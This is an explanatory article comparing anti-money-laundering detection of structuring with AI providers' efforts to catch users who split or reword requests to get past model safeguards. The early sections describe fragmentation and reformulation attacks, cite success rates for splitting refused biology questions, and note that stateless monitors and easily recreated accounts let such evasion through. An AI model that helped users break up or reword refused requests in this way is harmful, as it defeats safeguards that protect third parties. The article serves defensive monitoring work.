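# Detecting users who split or reword requests to evade AI safeguards: what account monitoring can learn from anti-money-laundering

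## What is structuring, and what resembles it in AI use?

Structuring means splitting a financial transaction into smaller ones so that none triggers a report to the authorities or an alert inside the bank. In the United States, it usually involves cash. Banks there must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who wants to avoid a report can make several deposits below that amount. Structuring is also called smurfing, a term that often implies that several people make the deposits.

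Some users of AI models do something that resembles structuring. Models like ChatGPT and Claude refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. A user who wants the answer anyway may split the task into harmless-looking parts or reword it until the model complies. Banks have looked for structuring for about four decades. Can their methods also catch AI users who split or reword requests?

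### The $10,000 rule

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, as criminals increasingly used banks to move money. The Act requires financial institutions to report certain transactions and lets the Treasury set the reporting thresholds. In 1972, the Treasury set the threshold for cash at $10,000. Under *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) for any deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment that involves more than $10,000 in currency. Filing a CTR does not imply wrongdoing, because the amount alone triggers it, whether the cash comes from drug sales or a used-car lot.

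Splitting a deposit within one day at one bank should not avoid a report. A companion rule, the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires the bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. All the bank's domestic branches count, so $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon add up to a reportable $11,000. But the duty depends on what the bank knows and covers only one bank and one day. Customers who want to avoid a report therefore spread their cash over several days, several banks or several people.

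The gambler Waldemar Ratzlaf tried all of these in 1988. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he owed a Nevada casino $160,000, arrived with $100,000 in cash, and learned that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to go with him, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques of $9,500 each. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more. Prosecutors never alleged that the money came from crime.

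People split cash transactions for many reasons. Drug dealers want to hide where their money came from, and tax evaders want to hide that they have it. The Supreme Court added some milder motives. A small business owner might bring in $9,500 twice a week to lower the odds of a tax audit, and other depositors might fear that bank reports will attract burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

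Before 1986 prosecutors had no reliable charge against people who split transactions to avoid reports. Banks, not customers, had the duty to report, and a bank that saw only small transactions had nothing to report. Courts in several appeals circuits did not regard structuring as a crime, which hampered cases against drug-money launderers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Congress responded in October 1986 by making it an offence to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rule. A Senate report on the legislation gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques, at two banks or on two days, so that neither bank files a CTR. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another law or moves more than $100,000 in a year as part of a pattern of illegal activity, according to FindLaw's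 *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Structuring is a crime even if the cash was earned legally, but prosecutors have to prove that the person meant to evade the rule.

Inflation has made the limit much tighter. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, calculates that the 1972 limit would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. It estimates that adjusting the limit for inflation would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a House bill, would raise the limit to $30,000, as would the Senate bill covered in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that his department was considering higher limits that would reflect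 how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The national limit had not changed by then.

By contrast, Blankenship (2026) reported in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, issued the order.

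### From alert to report

A deposit of $9,500 doesn't trigger a CTR, so the authorities have to learn of structuring through a different form, the suspicious activity report (SAR). A financial institution files a SAR confidentially when it knows or suspects that activity is unlawful or designed to evade reporting. SARs also have minimum amounts, currently $5,000 or $2,000 depending on the type of institution, but someone must always judge that the activity looks suspicious.

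*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes how banks reach that judgement. Software scans the transactions and raises alerts. A bank officer reviews each alert and either dismisses it or reports it to the national authority, which in the US is FinCEN. The bank is not allowed to disclose information about its alerts. Traditional systems use fixed if-then rules written by experts. These experts can draw on typologies, which are patterns of behaviour that investigators associate with a kind of financial crime, such as a run of cash deposits just under $10,000.

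Jensen and Iosifidis write F(x) for the probability that a transaction with features x should be reported. The system raises an alert when F(x) ≥ ε, a threshold the bank picks. Since one transaction often reveals little, x can also describe all the activity on an account, or a client with all their accounts.

Banks therefore work with both the public $10,000 limit in the CTR rule and the thresholds in their own alert systems. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) explains that these internal thresholds are confidential and that banks generally set them below $10,000 because they know about structuring.

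### How a model's safeguards judge a request

The companies that run AI models for the public (the providers) mostly rely on two kinds of safeguard. The first is the trained refusal. During training, the provider rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. The model learns a tendency to decline text that resembles what it declined in training, rather than a list of forbidden questions. The second is the classifier, a separate and often smaller model that checks the user's input before the main model answers, or the output before it reaches the user. The classifier returns a score, say from 0 to 1, and the provider's software blocks the exchange if the score reaches a chosen cutoff.

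Both work like a threshold. If h(x) is how harmful a request x looks and τ is the cutoff, the safeguard blocks the request when h(x) ≥ τ. This is the bank's alert formula with a request in place of a transaction. The formula fits trained refusals less well, because nobody sets τ explicitly and the same request may be refused once and answered the next time. The consequences of crossing the threshold also differ, since a bank accepts the large deposit and reports it to the government, whereas a safeguard withholds the answer.

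For evasion, it matters that x is usually small. A model can take account of earlier messages in the same conversation, but standard monitors treat each conversation in isolation, as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper tests splitting on fifty difficult biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse, using an automated tool to divide each question into less alarming ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the original questions and 42% of the parts. For GPT-5 the figures were about 1% and 48%. Claude's 3% is partly a result of how the questions were chosen, since the researchers kept only those that Claude models had refused, but GPT-5 had no role in the selection and its gap is just as wide. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are better evidence that splitting can work than of how often it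 works in late 2026.

### Fragmentation and reformulation

Fragmentation is dividing a task that a model would refuse into requests that each look acceptable. Brown and colleagues call it decomposition, and say that providers' own reports document it in real misuse. Suppose a school's tutoring assistant is instructed not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for an outline in one conversation, a sample opening in another and a paragraph on each point in several more, then pastes the results together. In the notation above, the pupil has replaced x with parts x₁ to xₙ, and h(xᵢ) is below τ for every part.

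Reformulation is rewording a refused request until the model answers it. Another pupil asks the same assistant for the whole essay, gets a refusal, and keeps describing the essay as something else until the assistant writes it. Here a single new request x′ with the same aim replaces x, but h(x′) falls below τ.

Fragmentation resembles structuring more closely than reformulation does, though reformulation also has a faint counterpart in banking. According to the dissent in the Ratzlaf case, the gambler and his wife tried at some banks to buy two cheques at once, and cancelled when they heard that the bank would have to file a report. They had found the limit by attempting a purchase above it, and adjusted. But a customer who comes back with less cash has changed the amount that the reporting rule depends on, and the bank is right not to file a CTR on $9,500. A user who rewords a request has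 changed only its description, so if the new version succeeds, the safeguard has made a mistake. Fragmentation need not involve such a mistake, because each part may be harmless, and a monitor that looked at it alone would be right to let it through.

### Terms for monitoring and its errors

A provider has to keep a record to see more than the single part. Brown and colleagues propose a defence that stores a user's past requests and the model's responses, checks them together for signs of misuse, and blocks the user if it finds enough evidence. The table below defines terms used for such systems. The examples for the last four terms use the same invented provider with 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people evading its safeguards.

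| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One continuous conversation with a model | Three conversations on Monday and two on Tuesday are five sessions. |
| Account | The registration under which a provider groups a user's sessions | Those five sessions, all under one login, belong to one account. |
| Stateless monitor | A monitor that judges each request or conversation without any record of earlier ones | Ten requests in separate sessions score 0.4 each against a cutoff of 0.5, and the monitor raises no alert. |
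| Stateful monitor | A monitor that keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one | A rule that flags five scores of 0.4 or more within a week raises an alert at the fifth of those ten requests. |
| Linkage | Evidence that several accounts or sessions belong to the same person or group | Four accounts with ten requests each share a payment card, so the provider examines them as one history of 40 requests. |
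| Base rate | How common real cases are among everything monitored | 100 evaders in 100,000 accounts is a base rate of 0.1%. |
| Recall | The share of real cases that a detector catches | The detector flags 80 of the 100 evaders, a recall of 80%. |
| False-positive rate | The share of innocent cases that a detector flags | It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent accounts, a rate of 1%. |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are real | Of 1,079 flagged accounts 80 are real cases, a precision of about 7%. |

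This detector flags four in five evaders and only 1% of innocent users, yet about thirteen of every fourteen accounts it flags are innocent. This is because the base rate of evasion is low. Innocent accounts outnumber evaders by 999 to 1, so 1% of the innocent accounts is still many more than four-fifths of the evaders.

### Where the comparison could fail

A bank can add two deposits of $6,000 to get $12,000 without interpreting them, but requests to a model have no common unit. Ten questions about chemistry may be exam revision or one dangerous project, and adding up their risk scores does not settle which. The danger depends on what the answers yield in combination, and the user may combine them where the provider cannot look. In the attack that Brown and colleagues tested, a second, weaker model under the attacker's control assembles the final answer. A bank can total the deposits first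 and ask about motives afterwards, but a provider has to guess the user's goal before it knows which requests belong together.

The bank's reporting limit is also a published number, so customers who want to avoid a report can stay just below it, and investigators can look for amounts such as $9,500. AI users have no published limit to stay below, but they see a refusal immediately, whereas banks don't tell customers about alerts. A patient user can therefore learn roughly what the model will refuse by trying different requests. Each failed attempt remains in the account's history, if the provider keeps one.

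AI services often know less than banks do about who their customers are. International standards require banks to identify their clients, and the American aggregation rule would be of little use if a bank could not tell whose deposits to add together. Many AI services open an account for anyone with an email address or a phone number. The stateful defence that Brown and colleagues propose assumes a stable account or other identifier, so a user who registers again under a new email address starts with an empty history.

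## How do banks detect transactions split to stay under a threshold?

Banks know who their customers are, so the simplest way to detect structuring is to add up each customer's cash transactions over several days. The bank's software raises an alert if the total is suspiciously high. Other methods use the distribution of all transaction amounts at a bank, the network of payments between accounts, or bank officers' decisions on earlier alerts.

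### Red flags

Banks learn what structuring looks like partly from published typologies, often known as red flags. In the US, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal bank regulators coordinate, publishes a manual for the examiners who inspect banks. One of its appendices, *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, includes these signs of structuring:

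- A customer deposits or withdraws cash in amounts just below a reporting threshold.
- A customer regularly uses a cash machine to make several deposits below a threshold.
- Deposits come in through several branches of one bank, or from a group of people who enter a branch at the same time.
- A customer makes frequent cash deposits to accounts that supposedly have nothing to do with each other.
- A customer pays money into several accounts, usually less than $3,000 at a time, then combines it in one account and sends it abroad.
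- A customer hesitates to go ahead after hearing that the bank must file a report.

The appendix has a separate list for terrorist financing, drawn mainly from 2002 guidance by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The list includes transfers kept small, apparently to avoid identification or reporting rules, and people who deal in cash and share an address or phone number. Shared contact details can link deposits that otherwise look unrelated.

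Some of these signs are visible only to a person, such as a cashier who sees four people with envelopes of cash come in together. Staff may also spot traces of structuring that happened elsewhere. FFIEC's *Structuring*, another appendix, describes money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, which suggest that someone bought them in small batches to stay under the limits. But software can check the amounts, dates, branches and account holders in the bank's records for every customer every day.

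### Rules and rolling windows

To automate a red flag, a bank has to define it numerically. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes the filters that software vendors typically offer. One flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another flags smaller transactions that add up to a substantial sum, such as $3,000 transactions that total $30,000 over 15 days. The software can group transactions by name or tax number to get one total for a customer with several accounts.

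The manual also warns against structuring filters that react only when a customer's cash exceeds $10,000 in a day. Such a filter repeats the CTR rule and misses the people who are avoiding it.

A rolling window fixes this by adding up several days. If d(t) is the cash a customer deposits on day t, the total for a window of w days is

S(t) = d(t) + d(t−1) + … + d(t−w+1)

and the bank raises an alert when S(t) reaches a threshold θ. The next day the window moves forward by one day, dropping the oldest deposit and adding the newest.

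A hypothetical customer has $27,000 in cash. On Monday she deposits $9,000 at each of three branches. No single deposit exceeds $10,000, but the daily total does, so the bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) if it knows that all three deposits are hers. If she instead spread the cash over the week, her total would still trigger an alert at a bank that flags seven-day totals of $20,000 or more.

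| Day | Deposit | Daily sum above $10,000? | Seven-day total | Window rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $6,000 | No | $6,000 | No alert |
| Tuesday | $5,000 | No | $11,000 | No alert |
| Wednesday | $5,500 | No | $16,500 | No alert |
| Thursday | $4,500 | No | $21,000 | Alert |
| Friday | $6,000 | No | $27,000 | Alert |

The bank files no CTR on any of these days, and the filter for amounts between $7,000 and $10,000 finds nothing. Only the window rule raises an alert, on Thursday. Under FinCEN's ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, the deposits are structuring if the customer's purpose was to avoid a CTR. The CTR rule counts cash day by day, except that cash deposited on a Saturday counts towards the next business day, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

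A rolling window can catch deposits that calendar-week totals would miss. If the customer made the same five deposits from one Thursday to the next Wednesday, the calendar-week totals would be $11,000 and $16,000, both under $20,000. A rolling window would reach $21,000 on the Tuesday.

Choosing the window w and the threshold θ is harder. A longer window catches people who split their cash more slowly. The FFIEC manual mentions rolling 30-day reports, and reviews of 30, 60 or 90 days for purchases of cheques and money orders. But honest businesses also take in more cash in a month than in a week, so a 30-day window with the same $20,000 threshold would flag a café that deposits $1,000 every working day.

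Banks often adjust their rules to the customer. A rule-based system might apply one rule to all retail customers and a stricter one to a riskier group. Systems that the FFIEC calls "intelligent" compare an account with its own history or with similar accounts. For example, a cheque-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers, so large cash deposits would be unusual. If one such business has made them for years, they will match its own history and stand out only in a comparison with other cheque-cashing businesses.

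The rule only produces an alert, which a member of staff has to review. If someone deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, for example, the FFIEC tells banks to look into the nature of the transactions and the account's history before concluding that this is structuring.

A bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report merely because a customer's transactions are near $10,000, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025). The US agencies still expect banks to run programmes that can detect structuring. Software can look for the pattern, but someone has to judge the purpose, often from facts that are not in the transaction data, such as whether the customer owns a café.

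### The bunching test

A rule is much less useful when customers know its numbers. Someone who knew about the seven days and the $20,000 could deposit the cash more slowly. Banks keep such numbers confidential, but bank employees have helped launderers in several known cases, so a leak is plausible.

Jensen and colleagues designed a test for whether customers behave as if they knew a confidential threshold. It uses the economic concept of "bunching", in which people cluster on one side of a threshold where their incentives change. For example, if a tax rate jumps at a certain income, unusually many people may report an income slightly below it. Likewise, if launderers know that a bank checks transactions of T or more, there should be unusually many transactions just below T and unusually few just above it.

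The test needs only a list of transaction amounts and the threshold, with no names or dates. It relies on two assumptions, which the researchers did not test. The first is that launderers keep the pieces fairly close to the threshold, because smaller pieces mean more transactions, and each one takes time or a payment to a helper. The second is that nobody splits the very largest transactions, so the far end of the distribution is the same as it would be without evasion.

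They begin by converting each amount t to a logarithm, centred on the threshold:

z = ln(t) − ln(T)

If T is $10,000, a transaction of $10,000 gets the value 0, one of $5,000 gets −0.69, and one of $20,000 gets 0.69. Many transactions are small and a few are huge, but on a logarithmic scale the amounts come closer to a bell curve, which is easier to model. The researchers drop the smallest and largest 0.1% of transactions and sort the rest into bins, with one bin edge exactly at 0.

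For data like theirs, the formula they use gives bins about 0.7 wide on a natural-log scale, so with a $10,000 threshold the first bin below it would run from roughly $5,000 to $10,000. The test therefore compares whole bands of amounts on either side of the threshold rather than checking for a spike at $9,900.

The next step is to estimate what the histogram would look like if nobody evaded the threshold. The researchers leave out the bins near it, where evasion would have changed the numbers, and fit a smooth curve to the others:

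nᵢ = β₀ + β₁μᵢ + β₂μᵢ² + … + βₚμᵢᵖ

Here nᵢ is the share of all transactions in bin i, μᵢ is the middle of the bin, and the β terms are the coefficients that the fitting procedure estimates. The highest power, p, is half the number of bins. The curve then gives a predicted share n̂ᵢ for each bin that they left out. The test statistic, written ζ (zeta), adds the excess below the threshold to the deficit above it:

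ζ = Σ (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) over the bins just below T + Σ (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ) over the bins just above T

Suppose the curve predicts that 8% of transactions fall just below the threshold and 5% just above, but the real shares are 8.6% and 4.8%. Then ζ is 0.6% + 0.2%, or 0.8%.

A small positive value of ζ could be due to chance. To check, the researchers use bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, allowing repeats, then refit the curve and recalculate ζ. They do this 10,000 times and take the 5th percentile of the ζ values as a lower limit. If this limit is above zero, they count the result as evidence of smurfing.

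They first tried the test on two simulated datasets, of 50,000 and 250,000 transactions. To imitate smurfing, they picked 0.1% or 0.5% of the transactions, all from the two bins above the threshold, and replaced each with several equal pieces from the bin below. Every version of the test used one bin below the threshold, but they varied the number of bins above it. The table gives ζ in percent, with the lower limit in brackets.

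| Bins above the threshold | 50,000 transactions, 0.1% split | 50,000 transactions, 0.5% split | 250,000 transactions, 0.1% split | 250,000 transactions, 0.5% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.19 (−0.06) | 1.20 (0.90) | 0.26 (0.12) | 1.25 (1.08) |
| Two | −0.15 (−0.57) | 1.05 (0.61) | 0.30 (0.10) | 1.50 (1.29) |
| Three | Not tried | Not tried | 0.27 (−0.10) | 1.88 (1.47) |

Every version detected smurfing when the researchers split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, two of the three versions detected it in the larger dataset, and neither version did in the smaller one. In the smaller dataset, splitting 0.1% meant replacing 49 transactions with 106 smaller ones. With two bins above the threshold, that should raise ζ by about 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the error in the fitted curve, since ζ was −0.46% before any splitting.

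These simulations also favour the test somewhat. The amounts follow a bell curve exactly, and the simulated launderers behave just as the test assumes.

The researchers then used real transactions from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They looked at two types of transaction, without disclosing the types or the thresholds, and found no evidence of smurfing in either. The result closest to showing smurfing was a ζ of 0.12% with a lower limit of −0.01%, for the type with about 250,000 transactions.

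The result for the other type, with about 50,000 transactions, does not rule out smurfing. With two bins above the threshold, ζ was −3.22%, so the curve was further off than in any of the simulations. Splitting 0.5% of transactions raised ζ by about 1.5 points in the simulated data, so smurfing on that scale at Spar Nord would still have left ζ well below zero.

A second check adds a little evidence. The bank stopped using the threshold for this smaller group in 2020 or 2021, after which launderers who knew about it would have had no reason to stay below it. The researchers compared amounts from the month before the change with those from the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). They did find one when they used more than two months of data, but they think a Covid-19 lockdown during those periods explains it. American banks may be able to make a similar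 comparison if the Treasury raises the $10,000 limit, since deposits that cluster just below it should then spread out.

Even a clearly positive result shows only that some customers are evading the threshold, not which ones. In the smaller simulated dataset, the bin just below the threshold would hold about 3,800 ordinary transactions. When the researchers split 0.5% of all transactions, they added 534 pieces to that bin. About one in eight transactions there was then part of a smurfing scheme, but the test cannot identify which ones. A bank could respond by changing its threshold or looking for a leak, but it could not justify an alert on any particular customer.

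### Searching the network of payments

Adding up each customer's transactions also fails when the customer gets help. Suppose a launderer sends $9,000 to each of five acquaintances, and each passes the money on to the same account. The acquaintances are smurfs, a type of money mule (someone who moves money for criminals through their own account). Many rules check each pair of accounts separately, so they detect only five modest payments out and five in.

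Graph methods treat accounts as points and payments as lines between them, and search for suspicious patterns. The launderer in this example produced a scatter-gather pattern, in which money leaves one account, passes through several others and comes together again. In a gather-scatter pattern, many accounts pay into one, which then pays many others.

*GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how closely the network of payments around an account resembles a smurfing pattern. The score uses a record of which accounts have paid which others and ignores the amounts and dates.

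To score account A, the method first collects the accounts that A has dealt with directly, which form an inner ring. The accounts that those have dealt with, apart from A and each other, form an outer ring. In a pure scatter-gather pattern every account in the inner ring has a link to every account in the outer ring, because all the mules pay the same destination. Accounts within the same ring have no links, because the mules don't pay each other. The simpler version of the score, which ignores the direction of payments, comes down to

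score = (share of possible links between the rings that exist) − (share of possible links within the rings that exist)

and runs from −1 to 1. If A pays B, C and D, who all pay E, the inner ring is B, C and D and the outer ring is E. All three possible links between the rings exist and none within them, so A scores 1. If B and C have also paid each other, one of the three possible links within the inner ring exists, and the score falls to 0.67. Now take an ordinary customer who deals with three businesses, each of which deals with ten other people. The outer ring has 30 accounts, and only 30 of the 90 possible links between the rings exist. If there are none within them, the customer scores 0.33.

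The score also works for the mules. For B, the inner ring is A and E, and the outer ring is C and D. Every link between the rings exists, so B also scores 1. A second version of GARG-AML that uses the direction of payments usually did worse, even though laundered money mostly flows one way. One reason is that its formula works well for the sender but badly for the mules in the middle.

Large companies can make the outer ring enormous, because anyone who pays an electricity supplier is two steps away from all its other customers. Deprez and colleagues therefore divide the network into communities of closely connected accounts and delete the payments between communities. In one of their datasets, this removed 4% of the payments in scatter-gather patterns but 57% of those in gather-scatter patterns.

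The researchers had no real bank data to test the method on, because such data are too sensitive to share, so they generated 66 artificial networks and inserted smurfing patterns into them. On average, 53% of the ten highest-scoring accounts in a network belonged to a smurfing pattern. This share rose to 98% when the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that learns a series of if-then questions, on the scores of each account and its neighbours. However, these averages include very small networks in which 40% to 74% of all accounts were part of a pattern, so finding ten of them was easy.

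The decision tree was better at finding the pattern when it stood apart from the rest of the network. In that case, 78% of the tree's top ten results belonged to the pattern, compared with 34% when existing customers acted as mules and their ordinary payments surrounded the suspicious ones.

The researchers also used two larger datasets, one with about 515,000 accounts and the other with about two million, from a simulator that models people, companies and banks. The table shows results for all kinds of laundering. An account counts as a launderer if more than 10% of its transactions were laundering. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random launderer above a random innocent account, so 50% is no better than guessing.

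| Method | AUC, smaller dataset | Launderers in the top 1,000, smaller dataset | AUC, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowScope | 50.0% | 4 | 50.0% |
| GARG-AML score alone | 61.2% | 16 | 55.1% |
| GARG-AML with boosted trees | 77.2% | 135 | 80.7% |
| GraphSAGE, network shape only | 77.5% | 40 | 76.9% |
| GraphSAGE with transaction details | 96.8% | 717 | 96.9% |

FlowScope is an older method that looks for intermediaries who pass on nearly everything they receive. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. GraphSAGE is a neural network that learns from the accounts connected to a given account, and it did best by far when it also had details such as the amounts, the number of payments and the currencies. Picking 1,000 accounts at random from the smaller dataset would yield about four launderers, so the GARG-AML score alone is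 only modestly better than chance.

The score has some advantages over GraphSAGE. A bank can calculate it without any known cases of laundering, and an investigator can see why an account scored highly, which helps in writing a SAR. The score also did well at detecting accounts in the larger dataset where more than 90% of transactions were laundering, with an AUC of 91.3%, against 79.5% for GraphSAGE with transaction details. Very few accounts had that large a share, though, and launderers usually mix in some legitimate payments.

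A bigger problem for any method of this kind is that a bank can't see payments between accounts at other banks, which make up most of the network. In the simulated data, a single bank saw on average only 7% of the two-step network around its clients, and GARG-AML couldn't reliably detect laundering from that. When the 50 largest simulated banks pooled their data, they could see 42%, and the method worked about as well as on the full network. Real banks face privacy rules and commercial objections to sharing that much data. A launderer whose mules use different banks is therefore hard to find this way, even though every bank has checked its own customers' identities.

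### Learning from earlier reviews

GraphSAGE and the boosted trees need labelled examples of laundering, which a simulator can supply without error. At a real bank, the labels usually come from officers' decisions on past alerts. A model trained on these labels predicts the officers' decisions from the customer's background, transactions and previous alerts. The bank can use the predicted probability to decide which alerts officers should review first, and can also score all its customers and raise new alerts on those with the highest scores.

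Jensen and Iosifidis review several studies that did this with real data. Zhang and Trubey used 6,113 alerts from a US financial institution, of which officers had reported only 34. A model that predicts officers will dismiss every alert would therefore be right more than 99% of the time. Zhang and Trubey tried to correct for this imbalance by repeating reported alerts in the training data or leaving out some of the dismissed ones. Both methods helped one of their models, but a neural network performed best and needed neither.

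Jullum and colleagues had more data. Their dataset from a Norwegian bank included 750 transactions that officers had reported, 1,260 they had dismissed after a thorough investigation, and 14,932 they had dismissed after a brief look. The researchers added 16,192 transactions that had never raised an alert. They trained boosted trees to separate the reported transactions from all the others, and found that including those that had never raised an alert improved the results.

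Network information can also help. Eddin and colleagues used 500,000 flagged transactions from an undisclosed bank, about 3% of which had turned out to be truly suspicious. Their model improved when they added a measure of how close each account was to known illicit accounts in the payment network. But a model may not work equally well everywhere. Tertychnyi and colleagues trained one on clients from three countries, and its performance differed significantly between them.

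These labels record what officers decided, which is only indirect evidence of whether a customer laundered money, and banks receive little feedback on the reports they file. If officers routinely dismiss alerts about restaurants, a model trained on their decisions will rank restaurants low. Officers will then review fewer restaurants and have fewer chances to notice whether those dismissals were mistaken.

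The labels also cover only the customers whom the old system flagged. Jensen and Iosifidis set out when a bank can use a model trained on those customers to judge everyone else. If x is what the bank has recorded about a customer, y = 1 means that the bank should report the customer, and s = 1 means that the old system raised an alert, then the bank needs

P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x, s = 1)

Among customers with the same recorded features, those the system flagged must be no more likely to be launderers than those it didn't flag. This condition fails if alerts depend on information missing from the model's data, such as a cashier's report that a customer seemed nervous.

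Every type of launderer must also have had some chance of being flagged, a condition that matters more for structuring. Suppose all of a bank's alerts came from the seven-day rule in the earlier example. Someone who deposits $3,000 every working day never has more than $15,000 in the window, so no officer reviews the account and the training data contain no reported cases like it. Adding never-flagged transactions as innocent examples, as Jullum and colleagues did, can make this worse, because any structuring that the old rules missed goes into the training data as normal behaviour.

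A bank can avoid the need for labels by looking for unusual customers. Camino and colleagues combined three such methods on a million transactions from a company that makes anti-money-laundering software. The company's feedback was positive, but without labels there was little else to measure success by. Lorenz and colleagues tested seven such methods on labelled bitcoin transactions, and all seven did substantially worse than a model trained on the labels. Bitcoin payments may differ too much from bank payments to settle whether the same is true for banks.

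Banks can also choose more carefully which accounts officers investigate. Deng and colleagues developed a method that picks the next account by how much investigating it would improve the model. It did significantly better than picking accounts at random, but they had only 92 investigated accounts to test it on. For structuring, a bank would also have to pay officers to review some accounts that its rules have never flagged and that it has no particular reason to suspect.

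## How often are banks' alarms wrong, and what do their reports achieve?

Banks dismiss most of the alerts their software raises, and investigators never open most of the reports banks file. Critics often cite both facts as proof that the system mainly produces false positives, but that term covers several different errors.

Suppose a bakery owner deposits between $8,000 and $9,500 in cash several times in a month, and her bank's structuring rule raises an alert. Someone might call the alert a false positive for any of four reasons.

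| Reason | What happened at the bakery | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed alert | A bank officer sees the takings of a busy shop and closes the alert. | The bank |
| Unused report | The bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), but no investigator ever uses it. | Law enforcement |
| Lawful money | The owner kept her deposits small to avoid currency transaction reports (CTRs), but she earned the cash by selling bread. | Someone who traces the cash |
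| No structuring | The owner deposited whatever was in the till and never thought about CTRs. | The owner |

One alert can fit several rows. If the bank reports an owner who never thought about CTRs and nobody reads the report, both the second and last rows apply. A dismissed alert may still have been correct, because the officer who closed it could have missed a real launderer.

Most of the figures come from organisations with a stake in them. Banks pay for the monitoring, FinCEN runs the reporting system, and tax investigators use it.

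### Dismissed alerts

People in the industry often claim that more than 95%, or even 98%, of alerts are false. The origin of this claim is unclear, but some data come close to it. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large US banks that belong to the institute. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. This suggests that about 96% of alerts led to no SAR, but the figure is approximate because one SAR can cover several alerts, and a bank can also file one because a cashier noticed something. The institute is a trade group that considers the reporting rules outdated, so a high number of wasted alerts helps its case.

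Kevin Sullivan, who investigated money laundering for the New York State Police and now trains bank staff, gave a similar figure in *This Is Why It's So Hard To Stop Financial Crimes*, an article on the blog of the credit-reporting company Experian. He estimated the average "hit" rate at 2% to 8%, which would mean that banks dismiss 92% to 98% of alerts.

The most extreme figure comes from *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study of costs at 11 banks by GAO, the congressional auditor. One, a community bank with $500 million to $600 million in assets, reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs. GAO chose the 11 banks to differ in size and type, and warns that their results do not generalise to other banks.

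The table compares these figures with two from the machine-learning studies described in the previous section.

| Where the figure comes from | Alerts | Share reported or judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| One community bank, 2018 (GAO) | About 7,000 | 0.1% |
| A US financial institution (Zhang and Trubey) | 6,113 | 0.6% |
| An undisclosed bank (Eddin and colleagues) | 500,000 | About 3% |
| 19 large banks, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute) | About 16 million | About 4% |
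| A trainer's estimate (Experian) | None given | 2% to 8% |

These rates depend partly on where each bank sets its alert threshold. A bank that lowers the threshold will dismiss more alerts and may catch more launderers, so a rate of 0.1% could reflect badly chosen rules or great caution. The rates also rest on officers' decisions, so they are not precision in the strict sense.

Dismissing an alert can be cheap. The community bank spent about $4,100 on staff and outside help for each SAR it filed, including the cost of all the alerts that led to no report. That is roughly $37,000 for nine SARs, or about $5 per alert. Officers must therefore have closed most alerts within minutes, and the customers would not have noticed.

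Structuring makes up a large part of this work. Among the Bank Policy Institute's members that recorded alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned structuring. It can also be easier to report than other activity. At another community bank in GAO's study, most of the 51 SARs filed in 2018 were about structuring, and each of those took less than two hours to investigate and report. The bank's SARs cost $309 on average. A third bank spent about 80 hours on each of two reports about possible fraud against older customers.

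### Fear of penalties

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a launderer, but loses little by reporting an innocent customer. Suppose that a SAR costs c to file, that the fine for wrongly failing to file is F, and that q is the chance that not filing will lead to the fine. A bank that cares only about its own costs will file when

q × F > c

With a cost of $309 and a hypothetical fine of $1 million, the bank should file whenever q is above about 0.03%, or one in 3,200. The calculation leaves out the investigator's wasted time and any harm to the customer, because the bank bears neither. The formula is simplified, since large fines are usually for failures across a bank's whole monitoring programme rather than one missing report. But those fines give a bank reason to show examiners that it reports readily.

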